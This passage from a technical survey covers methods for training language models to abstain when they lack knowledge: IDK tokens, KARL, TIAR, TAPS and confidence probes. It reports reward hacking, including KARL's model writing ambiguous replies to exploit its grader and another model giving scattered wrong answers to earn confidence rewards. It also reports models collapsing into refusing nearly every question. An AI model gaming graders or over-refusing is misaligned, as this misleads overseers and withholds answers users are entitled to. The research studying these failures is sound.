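where $p_{\text{right}}$ is the probability of the right token and $p_{\max}$ that of the model's first choice. Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of", and the model gives "Germany" 0.6 and "France" 0.3. Then $\lambda=0.25$, so the target is 75% "France" and 25% IDK. When the model's first choice is right, an extra penalty discourages the IDK token.

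Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on a billion tokens in this way and tested it on completing factual sentences. They compared it with an untrained alternative, which samples several replies and answers only if most of them agree in meaning. The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers, calculated from their precision and recall:

| Test | Original model | Agreement between samples | IDK token |
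|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 52.0 / 48.0 | 52.5 / 24.1 | 52.0 / 19.7 |
| PopQA | 35.5 / 64.5 | 20.4 / 9.3 | 20.5 / 5.7 |
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1 / 51.9 | 38.9 / 16.6 | 40.6 / 16.5 |
| LAMA T-REx | 71.2 / 28.8 | 65.4 / 8.9 | 65.5 / 8.5 |
| LAMA SQuAD | 45.8 / 54.2 | 44.5 / 18.9 | 44.3 / 17.2 |

On TriviaQA, the trained model gave less than half as many wrong answers and no fewer right ones. On PopQA, its share of right answers fell by 15 points and its share of wrong ones by almost 59, which is worthwhile if $c$ is above about 0.26. The IDK token has only a small advantage over comparing samples, but it needs just one reply per question. In a hand-checked sample of 200 remaining errors, 9% were on questions the original model had answered correctly.

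The extra penalty and the cap of one half on $\lambda$ both matter. Without such safeguards, the model learned to put most of its probability on the IDK token everywhere. With both, the model used the token wrongly less often and still used it correctly almost as often. Training still failed for the two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters. Their initial probability for the new token was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss enormous.

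Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, use almost the same formula during supervised fine-tuning, in a method called SEAL where the token is named REJ. In the main experiments, SEAL searches among several possible replies and penalises those in which REJ has a high probability, and the model never writes the token itself. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 67.0% to 64.1%, while SEAL lowered it to 66.5%. On PopQA, the original model scored 33.2%, ordinary fine-tuning 32.3% and SEAL 39.0%. Some of the gain comes from the search, because without it SEAL scored 65.6% on TriviaQA and 36.3% on PopQA. For Mistral-7B, SEAL did better than ordinary fine-tuning on TriviaQA (60.6% against 58.8%) but remained below the original model's 62.9%.

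Huang and colleagues also let the model write REJ and replaced such replies with a refusal. At every setting they tried, SEAL correctly answered more known questions and refused more unknown ones than R-Tuning did. In a separate check on PopQA, the probability of REJ was below 0.1 for 75.2% of known questions, and REJ was among the three most probable tokens for 77.8% of unknown ones. The labels in that check came from the original Llama-3-8B, so they could be out of date for the fine-tuned model.

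Both methods recompute the target at every step, so it can't go out of date like a recorded label. But they judge knowledge by whether the model predicts the exact next token. If the next word is "physics" and the model predicts "physicist", part of the target moves to the rejection token even though the model knows the fact. Cohen and colleagues suggest restricting the loss to names and similar words, where fewer continuations are acceptable. Both methods also keep at least half of the target on the correct token, so the model continues to learn new facts from the training text, which may displace some it already knew.

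## Relabelling from the current model during training

Loss correction needs new measurements whenever the model changes, and reinforcement learning takes these measurements as part of training. The model being trained answers each question several times, a grader marks the answers, and a training step makes the better ones more probable. The method stores no labels or target replies, so when a question comes up again, the grades are based on the updated model's answers.

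### Rewards from a group of answers

Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the DeepSeekMath project. The model writes a group of $G$ replies to a question, often eight, and reply $i$ earns a reward $r_i$. Its advantage is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. GRPO also limits the size of each change and penalises the model for moving far from a reference model.

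A reply's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the others in its group. If right replies get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, a single right reply in a group of eight has an advantage of $\sqrt7\approx2.65$, while each of four right replies has an advantage of 1. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

*TruthRL* applies GRPO with a fixed reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. In a group with two right answers, four wrong ones and two refusals, the mean reward is −0.25, so the advantages are about 1.51 for right answers, −0.90 for wrong ones and 0.30 for refusals. Refusing is better than average because wrong answers outnumber right ones. With four right and two wrong, the advantage of refusing would be −0.30. So whether the fixed reward encourages refusal depends on the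 current model's accuracy when it answers, with a threshold of one half ($c=1$).

### KARL's reward and its two stages

KARL replaces the fixed reward with an explicit label that it takes afresh from each group. The current model writes eight replies, and KARL calls the question solvable if at least one is right. This is the "any" rule of Yang and colleagues, applied during training. The label sets the rewards:

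| | Right answer | Refusal | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable (at least one reply right) | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Not solvable (no reply right) | cannot occur | +1 | −1 |

On its own, this reward could teach the model to refuse before it has learned to use what it knows. KARL therefore divides training into two equal stages. In the first, half of the questions use the table above and the other half use a simpler reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under the simpler reward, every response in a group of only wrong answers and refusals gets 0, so the group can't push the model towards refusing. In the second stage, all questions use the table, and the model should gradually start refusing questions it still gets wrong.

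*KARL* reports a single pass over 19,200 training questions from Natural Questions, with Llama-3.3-70B as the grader. Labels can still be wrong even though every group gets a new one. For example, a question with a success probability of 0.1 counts as solvable in 57% of groups of eight. Such errors would partly cancel over many passes, but in a single pass each question is labelled only once.

Grader errors can also do more harm than with stored labels, because the model can learn to exploit them. When KARL also used the grader to identify refusals, the model being trained began to write ambiguous replies that could be graded as correct if they contained the answer and as uncertain if they didn't. KARL now detects refusals by matching fixed phrases and sends only the remaining replies to the grader.

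### Other ways to estimate what the model knows

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same test as KARL for reasoning problems, with groups of sixteen replies. A refusal earns +1 if no reply in the group is right and −1 if any is, and a separate reward covers correctness. The model must also judge its own draft before it answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, adding the refusal reward to ordinary GRPO cut wrong answers from 15.2% to 9.2% of all problems, while right answers fell only from 84.6% to 84.3%.

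Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, leave refusals out of the estimate. They divide the number of right answers by the number of attempts:

$$\hat p=\frac{n_{\text{right}}}{n_{\text{right}}+n_{\text{wrong}}}$$

TIAR keeps the fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1, computes the usual advantages, and adds $1-2\hat p$ to the advantage of each refusal. In the group with two right answers, four wrong ones and two refusals, $\hat p$ is 1/3, so the advantage of refusing rises from 0.30 to 0.63. Pan and colleagues first tried setting the reward for refusals to $1-2\hat p$, but this also shifted the group's mean and weakened the signal for right answers to hard questions, and accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

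The fixed reward already favours refusing whenever $\hat p$ is below one half, although they argue that it treats all questions as equally difficult. TIAR's adjustment changes sign at the same point, so it strengthens the existing preference without moving the threshold. The gain is correspondingly small. TIAR had a higher F1 score for abstention than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 test sets, and a result at least that good would occur 36% of the time if each comparison were a fair coin toss. Many of the test sets also concern questions with false premises or missing details rather than facts the model lacks.

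AWA-RL, which Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trains a model that searches Wikipedia before it answers. It estimates each question's success probability $p$ only once, from a checkpoint that never abstains. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and a refusal starts from a reward of

$$1-\max(p,\,0.05)^{\gamma},$$

where a smaller $\gamma$ encourages the model to answer. For $p=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.2$, a refusal earns 0.21, less than the 0.30 that an attempt earns on average. During training, AWA-RL lowers the reward if the current batch contains more refusals than expected and raises it if there are fewer.

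AWA-RL's estimates of the model's success probability can become stale, but it still grades attempts by the current model. Suppose the stored estimate for a question is 0.1, which sets the refusal reward at 0.37, and training then raises the real success probability to 0.6. An attempt now earns 0.6 on average, so answering earns more than refusing despite the outdated estimate. Supervised fine-tuning on a refusal target doesn't provide this correction.

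An and Xu judge the model's confidence labels by agreement among its answers instead of by correctness. The model writes ten answers and labels each "sure" or "unsure", and a smaller language model groups answers that mean the same. The model earns a reward for "sure" if at least five answers agree with the labelled one, and for "unsure" if fewer do. A separate reward for correct answers discourages the model from settling on one wrong answer. Because the model always answers, even when unsure, there are always attempts from which to estimate whether it knows the answer.

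| Method | Basis of the estimate | When it takes the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| KARL | Whether any of 8 replies is right | At each visit to a question |
| REIN | Whether any of 16 replies is right | At each visit |
| TIAR | Share of attempts in a group of 8 that are right | At each visit |
| AWA-RL | Share of right answers from an earlier checkpoint | Once, with a live correction for the whole batch |
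| An and Xu | Agreement among 10 answers | At each visit |

### What fresh labels add

For Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, *KARL* reports the following percentages. Rely, as before, adds a bonus for refusals to the share of right answers. The last column, calculated from the percentages, gives 1 point for a right answer and takes one away for a wrong answer:

| Training | Right / refused / wrong | Rely | Score at $c=1$ |
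|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 44.3 | −16.6 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 / 56.8 / 18.4 | 49.3 | 6.4 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | 56.3 | 12.6 |
| Fixed reward, as in TruthRL | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 59.8 | 23.4 |
| KARL's reward without the first stage | 36.0 / 50.0 / 14.0 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| KARL's first stage throughout | 50.6 / 18.0 / 31.4 | 65.4 | 19.2 |
| Full KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 66.8 | 26.0 |

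KARL gives 17.9 points more right answers than R-Tuning and slightly fewer wrong ones, so it is better at every value of $c$. R-Tuning imitates fixed targets, while KARL learns from rewards for its own replies. Either the fresh labels or the change of training algorithm could account for the difference, so the comparison doesn't show that stale labels were R-Tuning's problem. The fixed reward, which uses no solvability label, also beats R-Tuning at every $c$.

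The comparison between KARL's reward and the fixed reward tests the solvability rule. It doesn't isolate the effect of freshness either, because both rewards depend on the current model's answers. The rule adds only 1.2 points of Rely without the first stage and lowers the score at $c=1$. The schedule adds another 5.8 points of Rely.

The rule matters so little because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When a group contains only two kinds of reply, the advantages depend on which kind earns more, not on how much more. So in a group of wrong answers and refusals, KARL's rewards of −1 and +1 have the same effect as the fixed rewards of −1 and 0. The two schemes also have the same effect in groups of right answers and refusals, and in groups without refusals. They differ only when a group contains all three kinds of reply. KARL then rewards a refusal no more than a wrong answer, while the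 fixed reward for a refusal is halfway between those for wrong and right answers.

The full method's advantage over the fixed reward also depends on how bad a wrong answer is. KARL gave more right answers on every test, but also more wrong ones:

| Model and test | Fixed reward: right / wrong | KARL: right / wrong | KARL better if $c$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 34.9 / 11.5 | 42.7 / 16.7 | 1.5 |
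| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 61.4 / 6.3 | 67.9 / 8.6 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BioASQ | 39.0 / 4.0 | 57.7 / 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 71.9 / 10.0 | 80.0 / 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 11.9 / 5.1 | 26.3 / 24.2 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 39.2 / 8.6 | 51.7 / 17.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BioASQ | 25.2 / 7.0 | 43.0 / 21.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 83.6 / 8.2 | 87.2 / 10.5 | 1.6 |

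BioASQ contains biomedical questions. At $c=1$, KARL is ahead in seven rows, but for Qwen on Natural Questions it does worse than both the fixed reward and R-Tuning.

There is good evidence that stored labels would go out of date in this kind of training. Rewarding only right answers raised Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions from 38.7% to 56.3%, so Llama went from wrong answers or refusals to right answers on at least 17.6% of the test questions. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers raised accuracy only to 40.0%.

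A direct test would run KARL twice, once with solvability labels from the original model and once with fresh ones, and change nothing else. *KARL* doesn't include this test. The nearest substitute is in An and Xu's results. A method called SE-Tuning labels questions according to how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, then fine-tunes on those labels. GRPO-SE uses the same training data with reinforcement learning. An and Xu's own method also uses reinforcement learning but takes its confidence estimates from the current answers. The table gives $F1_{rel}$ after training on ParaRel:

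| Model and test | SE-Tuning | GRPO-SE | An and Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, ParaRel | 76.6 | 73.9 | 74.3 |
| Llama3-8B, TriviaQA | 47.7 | 65.0 | 70.8 |
| Llama3-8B, Natural Questions | 40.0 | 49.5 | 61.3 |
| Llama3-8B, SciQ | 31.0 | 57.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ParaRel | 76.5 | 79.0 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 45.4 | 72.0 | 81.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 47.2 | 55.3 | 66.8 |
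| Qwen2.5-7B, SciQ | 54.0 | 61.0 | 64.6 |

On the six tests from other datasets, changing the algorithm added 7 to 27 points, and switching to An and Xu's reward added another 4 to 12. Neither change helped consistently on ParaRel itself. Besides using fresh estimates, An and Xu judge each answer separately instead of giving the whole question one label. Fresh estimates may account for part of the 4 to 12 points, but the algorithm seems to matter more.

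### How refusals hide what a model knows

KARL and REIN count a refusal as not correct, so frequent refusals make a model look less knowledgeable than it is. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time when it tries. If it always tries, the chance that eight replies contain no correct answer is $0.7^8\approx6\%$. If it tries only one time in five, each reply is correct with probability $0.2\times0.3=0.06$, and the chance rises to $0.94^8\approx61\%$. The model's knowledge is the same in both cases, but in the second the label is usually "not solvable", and KARL rewards the refusals.

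These refusals then make further attempts rarer. Averaging GRPO's advantages over all possible groups of eight gives the success probability above which KARL's reward favours answering:

| Share of replies that attempt an answer | Threshold for answering |
|---|---|
| Nearly all | 0.22 |
| One in five | 0.37 |
| Almost none | 0.50 |

The fixed reward has a threshold of 0.50 throughout. Under KARL's reward, the outcome for the question with a success probability of 0.3 depends on how often the model initially attempts it. If the rate is above about 37%, training makes attempts more common, and below that it makes them rarer. Both outcomes are self-consistent labellings. This calculation treats the question in isolation, but it suggests why KARL's first stage helps. That stage uses a simpler reward that never favours refusing, so the model keeps answering while KARL is still measuring what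 it can answer.

REIN's larger groups reduce random error but not this bias. Huang and colleagues calculate that if none of sixteen replies is correct, the chance of a correct reply is at most 17%, with 95% confidence. That bound applies to the chance that the model both attempts an answer and gets it right. If the model attempts an answer one time in five, it could still be right up to 85% of the time when it does.

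TIAR avoids the bias by leaving refusals out of $\hat p$, but this leaves few attempts from which to estimate it. If the model attempts an answer one time in five, a group of eight replies contains 1.6 attempts on average. 17% of groups contain none, and for those TIAR makes no adjustment. A developer could instead add some replies to each group using a prompt that forbids refusing, and estimate what the model knows from those replies alone, but this requires extra sampling.

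### The abstention trap

*KARL* calls it an "abstention trap" when refusals take over early in training. With the fixed reward, the trap was most severe at 64 questions per training step. Llama soon refused every question, so all rewards in a group were equal and learning stopped.

It attributes the problem to the number of groups that contain wrong answers and refusals but no right answers. Early in training, these are the most common of the groups that affect how often the model refuses. In them, refusing gets a positive advantage whenever it is rewarded more than a wrong answer. The size of the reward makes no difference, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If wrong answers get 0, a reward of 0.05 for refusing has the same effect in these groups as a reward of 1. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of search without preliminary fine-tuning, a fixed reward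 of 0.05 for refusing, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, led the model to refuse 99.9% of questions.

Refusals can also spread to other tasks. After training on Natural Questions with the fixed reward, Llama refused 28.1% of the problems in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, compared with 2.1% before training and 11.3% after KARL.

The model can also get stuck never refusing. When KARL's first stage used only the simpler reward, refusals vanished, and the second stage never brought them back because there were none left to reward. The final model answered every question and got 44.5% wrong. Training on questions that were too easy, which the original model got right about 90% of the time, had a similar effect: the trained model refused only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong.

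### Why the penalty for drifting doesn't prevent collapse

GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model might seem to protect against this. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that it can fail. Let $v$ be a score that determines how often the model answers, so that it answers with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. In the simplest kind of policy-gradient training, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the push on $v$ for a question with success probability $p$ is

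$$\sigma'(v)\,\big[\,p-c(1-p)-\beta(v-v_0)\,\big].$$

The first two terms in the brackets are the expected score for answering. The last pulls $v$ back towards its original value $v_0$ with strength $\beta$. The factor $\sigma'(v) = \sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$ multiplies all the terms in the brackets. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 times, so the reward for answering and the pull back to the original model both weaken as the model refuses more often.

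The collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every training question scores worse on average than refusing every one.
- The decisions for different questions depend on shared weights, and the signal that separates easy questions from hard ones can move $v$ only within a limited range.
- Refusing is one of the actions the model can take during training.

If each question had its own independent $v$, the model would learn to answer and refuse nearly the right questions. With shared weights, the many hard questions push $v$ down for the easy ones as well. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so a developer who watches only the reward will see steady improvement.

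Che and colleagues also show that GRPO can cancel the effect of the penalty $c$ that the developer chose. When only one reply in a group of $G$ attempts an answer, its advantage is $+\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is wrong, whatever $c$ is. With $c=4.5$, the model should answer only if its success probability exceeds 0.82, but when attempts are this rare, GRPO encourages it to answer whenever that probability exceeds 0.5.

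They tested the collapse on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions that met the first condition. To rule out GRPO's division as the cause, they used a related algorithm without it. They then measured how likely the model was to answer 500 other questions that it answered well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94–97% right. When they removed only the reward signal from the hard training questions, the median stayed at 1.000. So refusals learned on hard questions had spread to easy ones, and what the model knew could still be measured accurately from its forced answers.

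One run with a seven-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast. It stayed near one answer in 10,000 for about 6,000 steps, well beyond the length of KARL's training, and then recovered on most of the questions. In all these runs, the first token had to be one of two that meant "answer" or "refuse". Nobody has shown that free-form refusals collapse in exactly this way.

The first condition also fits results from Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They trained two small models on medical exam questions with +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and various rewards for refusing. Before training, answering everything would have earned Granite-3.3-2B an average of −0.06 and Qwen-3-4B an average of 0.35. The table shows how often each model refused after training:

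| Reward for refusing | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 41% |

Granite mostly or always refused when the reward for refusing was above −0.06, and rarely when it was below. All four rewards for refusing used with Qwen were below 0.35, and it never refused more than 41% of the questions. The test had only about 100 questions, and higher rewards for refusing should lead to more refusals anyway. Still, a developer can check this condition before training with little compute. Llama failed the check on Natural Questions, where its original answers scored −0.17 on average under the fixed reward. *TruthRL* didn't report a collapse, and Che and colleagues suggest that its training questions may not have met the condition.

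### Training confidence without refusals

The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to remove refusing from training altogether. The model answers every question and reports a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $Y=1$ for a right answer and $Y=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$\alpha Y+1-(Y-q)^2.$$

The developer applies the threshold $c/(1+c)$ to $q$ only when people use the model. Since every reply is an attempt, refusals can't hide anything.

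The weight $\alpha$ has to be greater than 1. Without the first term, a model that honestly reports its success probability $p$ earns an average reward of $1-p(1-p)$. That is 0.79 for $p=0.3$ but 1 for $p=0$, so the model would gain by getting worse at hard questions and reporting a success probability of 0. With $\alpha=2$, the averages are 1.39 and 1, so the model earns more when it knows more. An and Xu saw this problem when they removed their reward for correct answers. Their model learned to give scattered wrong answers and say it was unsure, and it ended up abstaining on almost everything. Weights above 1 also worked best for them, although their confidence reward has a different form.

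In Che and colleagues' tests with $\alpha=2$, the 1.5-billion-parameter model went from answering 47% of questions to answering about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The larger model answered 98% of questions and reached 94% accuracy. A small linear probe on the model's activations supplied the confidence values, so these results don't show that a model would learn to state its confidence in words.

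### Relabelling in rounds

A developer could also get fresh labels without reinforcement learning by fine-tuning on knowledge labels for one pass, sampling new answers from the resulting checkpoint, relabelling the questions and continuing. Ten rounds of ten replies would take a hundred replies per question, whereas KARL's single pass took eight and used them for both labelling and training. Relabelling only the questions near the threshold would take fewer replies. The labelling prompt would have to forbid refusals, because otherwise the developer would count refusals learned in one round as ignorance in the next.

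Jha and colleagues combined supervised labels with reinforcement learning, but took the labels only once. They first fine-tuned Granite with R-Tuning's labels, or with refusals as the target for a random 30% of questions, and then applied GRPO. On competition mathematics, the model that started from R-Tuning's labels got 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong, while the one that started from random refusals got 35.0% right and 26.0% wrong. They attribute the difference to the number of refusals, because the model refused about 60% of the time after fine-tuning on R-Tuning's labels and about 30% after fine-tuning on random refusals. On the medical questions, R-Tuning's labels gave more right answers than random refusals (47% against 39%) but also more wrong ones (45% against 40%). Later reinforcement learning therefore doesn't reliably undo a bad first round, and a developer who relabels in rounds would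 need to control the share of refusals in each round as well as the accuracy of the labels.

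## Refitting a confidence estimator after training instead of training refusals

A developer can avoid stale training labels by training the model only to answer correctly, not to refuse. After training, a separate confidence estimator scores each answer, and the system withholds those that score too low. Some estimators need to learn from examples of right and wrong answers, but these are collected after the model's training ends, so that training can't make them out of date.

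*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this recipe TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". The researchers tested it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers, using questions from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. For each of the nine pairings of model and dataset, they trained the model with GRPO on 5,000 or 10,000 questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. They also trained the same starting models on the same questions with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the advantage of refusals during training.

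### Four confidence estimators

The average log-probability of the answer's tokens takes the least compute of the four estimators. A second estimator, P(True), compares the probabilities the model assigns to "True" and "False" when prompted with its own answer and asked whether it is true.

The third, semantic entropy, measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes it, the method samples several replies, groups those that mean the same, and computes the entropy over the groups. Suppose that, of ten replies about Lee DuBridge's field, three are "physics", three "physicist", two "music" and two "chemistry". Treated as four different answers, they have an entropy of 1.37. Grouping "physics" with "physicist" lowers it to 0.95. Like R-Tuning's entropy labels, this score can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

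The fourth is a linear probe that reads the finished model at the end of its answer, whereas GeoDe's probe reads the original model at the end of the question. It learns from the finished model's graded answers to the training questions. The model always takes its most probable next token in these tests, so one answer per question gives a label without sampling error, though grading errors remain. In 300 outputs that people also graded, the program that graded the tests rejected 25 correct answers and accepted one reply that wasn't correct.

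### Why coverage has to match

Suppose one model answers 500 of 10,000 questions and gets 5 wrong, while another answers 8,000 and gets 800 wrong. These counts don't show which model is better at choosing what to answer. To compare them at the same coverage, one can keep only the second model's 500 most confident answers. If 3 of those are wrong, the second model chooses better at that coverage.

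At equal coverage, the penalty $c$ for a wrong answer also doesn't affect which of two systems scores higher. Both answer the same number of questions, so the one with the lower risk has more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

A model trained to refuse answers a fixed share of questions, while an estimator can rank all the answers and keep any number of them. To compare the two at equal coverage, Zhang and colleagues counted how many questions each trained model answered and kept the same number of top-ranked answers from TAPS. They did the same with the starting model, which had no accuracy training.

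The table gives the percentage of answers that were wrong, averaged over the nine combinations. Coverage differs between rows, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| Coverage taken from | That method | Starting model, semantic entropy | Starting model, probe | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98 | 23.61 | 24.77 | 22.83 | 20.86 |
| TruthRL, refusals earn 0.5 | 28.08 | 31.40 | 31.46 | 27.46 | 25.95 |
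| TruthRL, refusals earn 0 | 26.93 | 31.29 | 31.46 | 27.39 | 26.04 |
| TruthRL, refusals earn −0.5 | 27.33 | 30.97 | 31.18 | 26.97 | 25.88 |
| UCPO | 31.96 | 24.63 | 26.14 | 25.53 | 22.55 |

R-Tuning did worse than the starting model with a filter on its answers. TruthRL clearly beat the filtered starting model, but TAPS with a probe did slightly better than TruthRL.

That last lead, of 0.9 points, may not mean much, because the study doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. TAPS's better average also comes from Qwen3-8B; on the other two models taken together, TruthRL with a refusal reward of zero was ahead by about 0.6 points. TruthRL had the lower risk in three of the nine combinations: Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA (16.2% against 17.6%), Llama on Natural Questions (33.6% against 35.2%) and Llama on PopQA (27.9% against 30.8%).

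TAPS has a clearer advantage in control because a developer can change its threshold at any time, while TruthRL needs retraining, and even then its coverage barely changes. Across its three refusal rewards, TruthRL's coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations. In a separate series of runs with Qwen2.5, coverage was almost complete when the refusal reward was −1, the same as for a wrong answer. Raising the reward to −0.9 made coverage drop abruptly, and further increases had little consistent effect.

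A smaller comparison also favours a separate estimator. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, left Qwen3-14B's answers unchanged and trained an add-on to judge whether each was right. They also trained the model itself to answer or refuse, using four variants of reinforcement learning. With the add-on, the model answered 30.9% of TriviaQA questions and got 14.5% of those wrong. The best reinforcement-learning variant answered 27.6% and got 22.1% of those wrong, so it was worse at any $c$. Each reinforcement-learning run took about two hours, against 38 minutes for the add-on. However, those runs used only 504 questions while the add-on used 2,000, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

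### Better answers or better refusals?

Abstention training can lower risk by improving the answers or by refusing the right questions. Zhang and colleagues separate the two by comparing each result with the starting model's answer to the same question. Let $a$ be the coverage and $r_0$ the share of all questions that the starting model gets wrong. The risk is then

$$r=\frac{r_0}{a}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-a}{a}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

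Answering ability, $G_{\text{ans}}$, is the number of wrong answers that became right minus the number of right answers that became wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. Distinguishing ability, $G_{\text{dis}}$, is the share of refused questions that the starting model got wrong.

For Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, the figures per 1,000 questions are as follows:

| | TruthRL | Starting model, semantic entropy |
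|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers at the start | 398 | 398 |
| Removed by better answers (net) | 45 | 0 |
| Removed by refusing | 235 | 237 |
| Wrong answers left | 118 | 161 |
| Risk among 727 answers | 16.2% | 22.1% |

Both systems refuse 273 questions and catch almost the same number of errors, so TruthRL's whole advantage here comes from better answers. The averages over the nine combinations show a similar pattern. TruthRL's distinguishing ability was 84.3%, compared with 84.6% for semantic entropy, 74.8% for P(True) and 59.5% for average log-probability. Its answering ability was 5.1%, compared with zero for the filters, which can't change the answers.

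The arithmetic is exact, but $G_{\text{dis}}$, like $F1_{rel}$, uses the original model to decide which questions count as "known", so it also gives credit for refusing questions that the model has since learned to answer. Because training improved the answers overall, this probably makes TruthRL's refusals look better than they are. The risks in the earlier table don't have this problem because they count only errors in the answers each system gives.

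### Does refitting keep the estimator accurate?

Accuracy training raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every combination, but it often weakened the model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama. The effect was extreme for Qwen2.5 on Natural Questions. At UCPO's coverage of 14.7%, the risk when selecting by semantic entropy rose from 19.8% before accuracy training to 36.9% after it. With a probe fitted to each checkpoint, the risk fell from 28.2% to 23.8%.

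One likely reason is that training makes a model repeat its mistakes more consistently. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers that instruction-tuned models assigned a probability of at least 0.95. Agreement between ten samples separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.535 for one model and 0.516 for another. GRPO may add to the problem. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of chance events and found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation made the models overconfident. That result may not apply to answering trivia questions, which is a different kind of task.

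Zhang and colleagues attribute the probe's stability to refitting, but their experiments can't confirm this because they never apply the old probe to the trained model. Being up to date can't be the whole explanation, since the other three estimators also take their scores from the new checkpoint, yet they weakened. Unlike them, the probe is fitted to graded answers, so it can detect whatever still separates right answers from wrong ones after the model's own confidence has stopped doing so.

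*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) makes the missing comparison between an old probe and a refitted one, though on a different task. The model reads a list of pairs and must say which item belongs with a given name, and a probe tries to read the right item from the activations. During GRPO training of an OLMo model on code, the old probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the loss.

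Other studies disagree about how quickly probes become less accurate as a model changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes that detect things like harmful requests and personal data. After fine-tuning with LoRA, 43% of them lost at least 0.05 of AUROC, compared with about 2% after quantization, which stores the weights less precisely. Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) took probes that tell true statements from false ones and moved them from a base Mistral model to its instruction-tuned version. They scored 95.8% on statements about cities, against 95.9% for new probes. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes that predict whether the model will answer correctly. A probe from an early stage of pretraining still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the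 final checkpoint.

Some of the disagreement may come from where each probe reads the activations. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that later training hardly affected probes that read the words of a text, but changed the information at the position where the model forms its answer. The TAPS probe reads the end of the answer, so it may need refitting more than a probe that reads the question.

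A probe's threshold can also become outdated while its ranking stays good. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a model on logic problems with a reward that let it claim, without proof, that a statement followed from given facts. Ten of the resulting models made this claim almost regardless of whether it was true. A probe from before the training still ranked problems where the statement followed against those where it didn't with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But with its old threshold, it misjudged 55% to 98% of the problems where the statement didn't follow.

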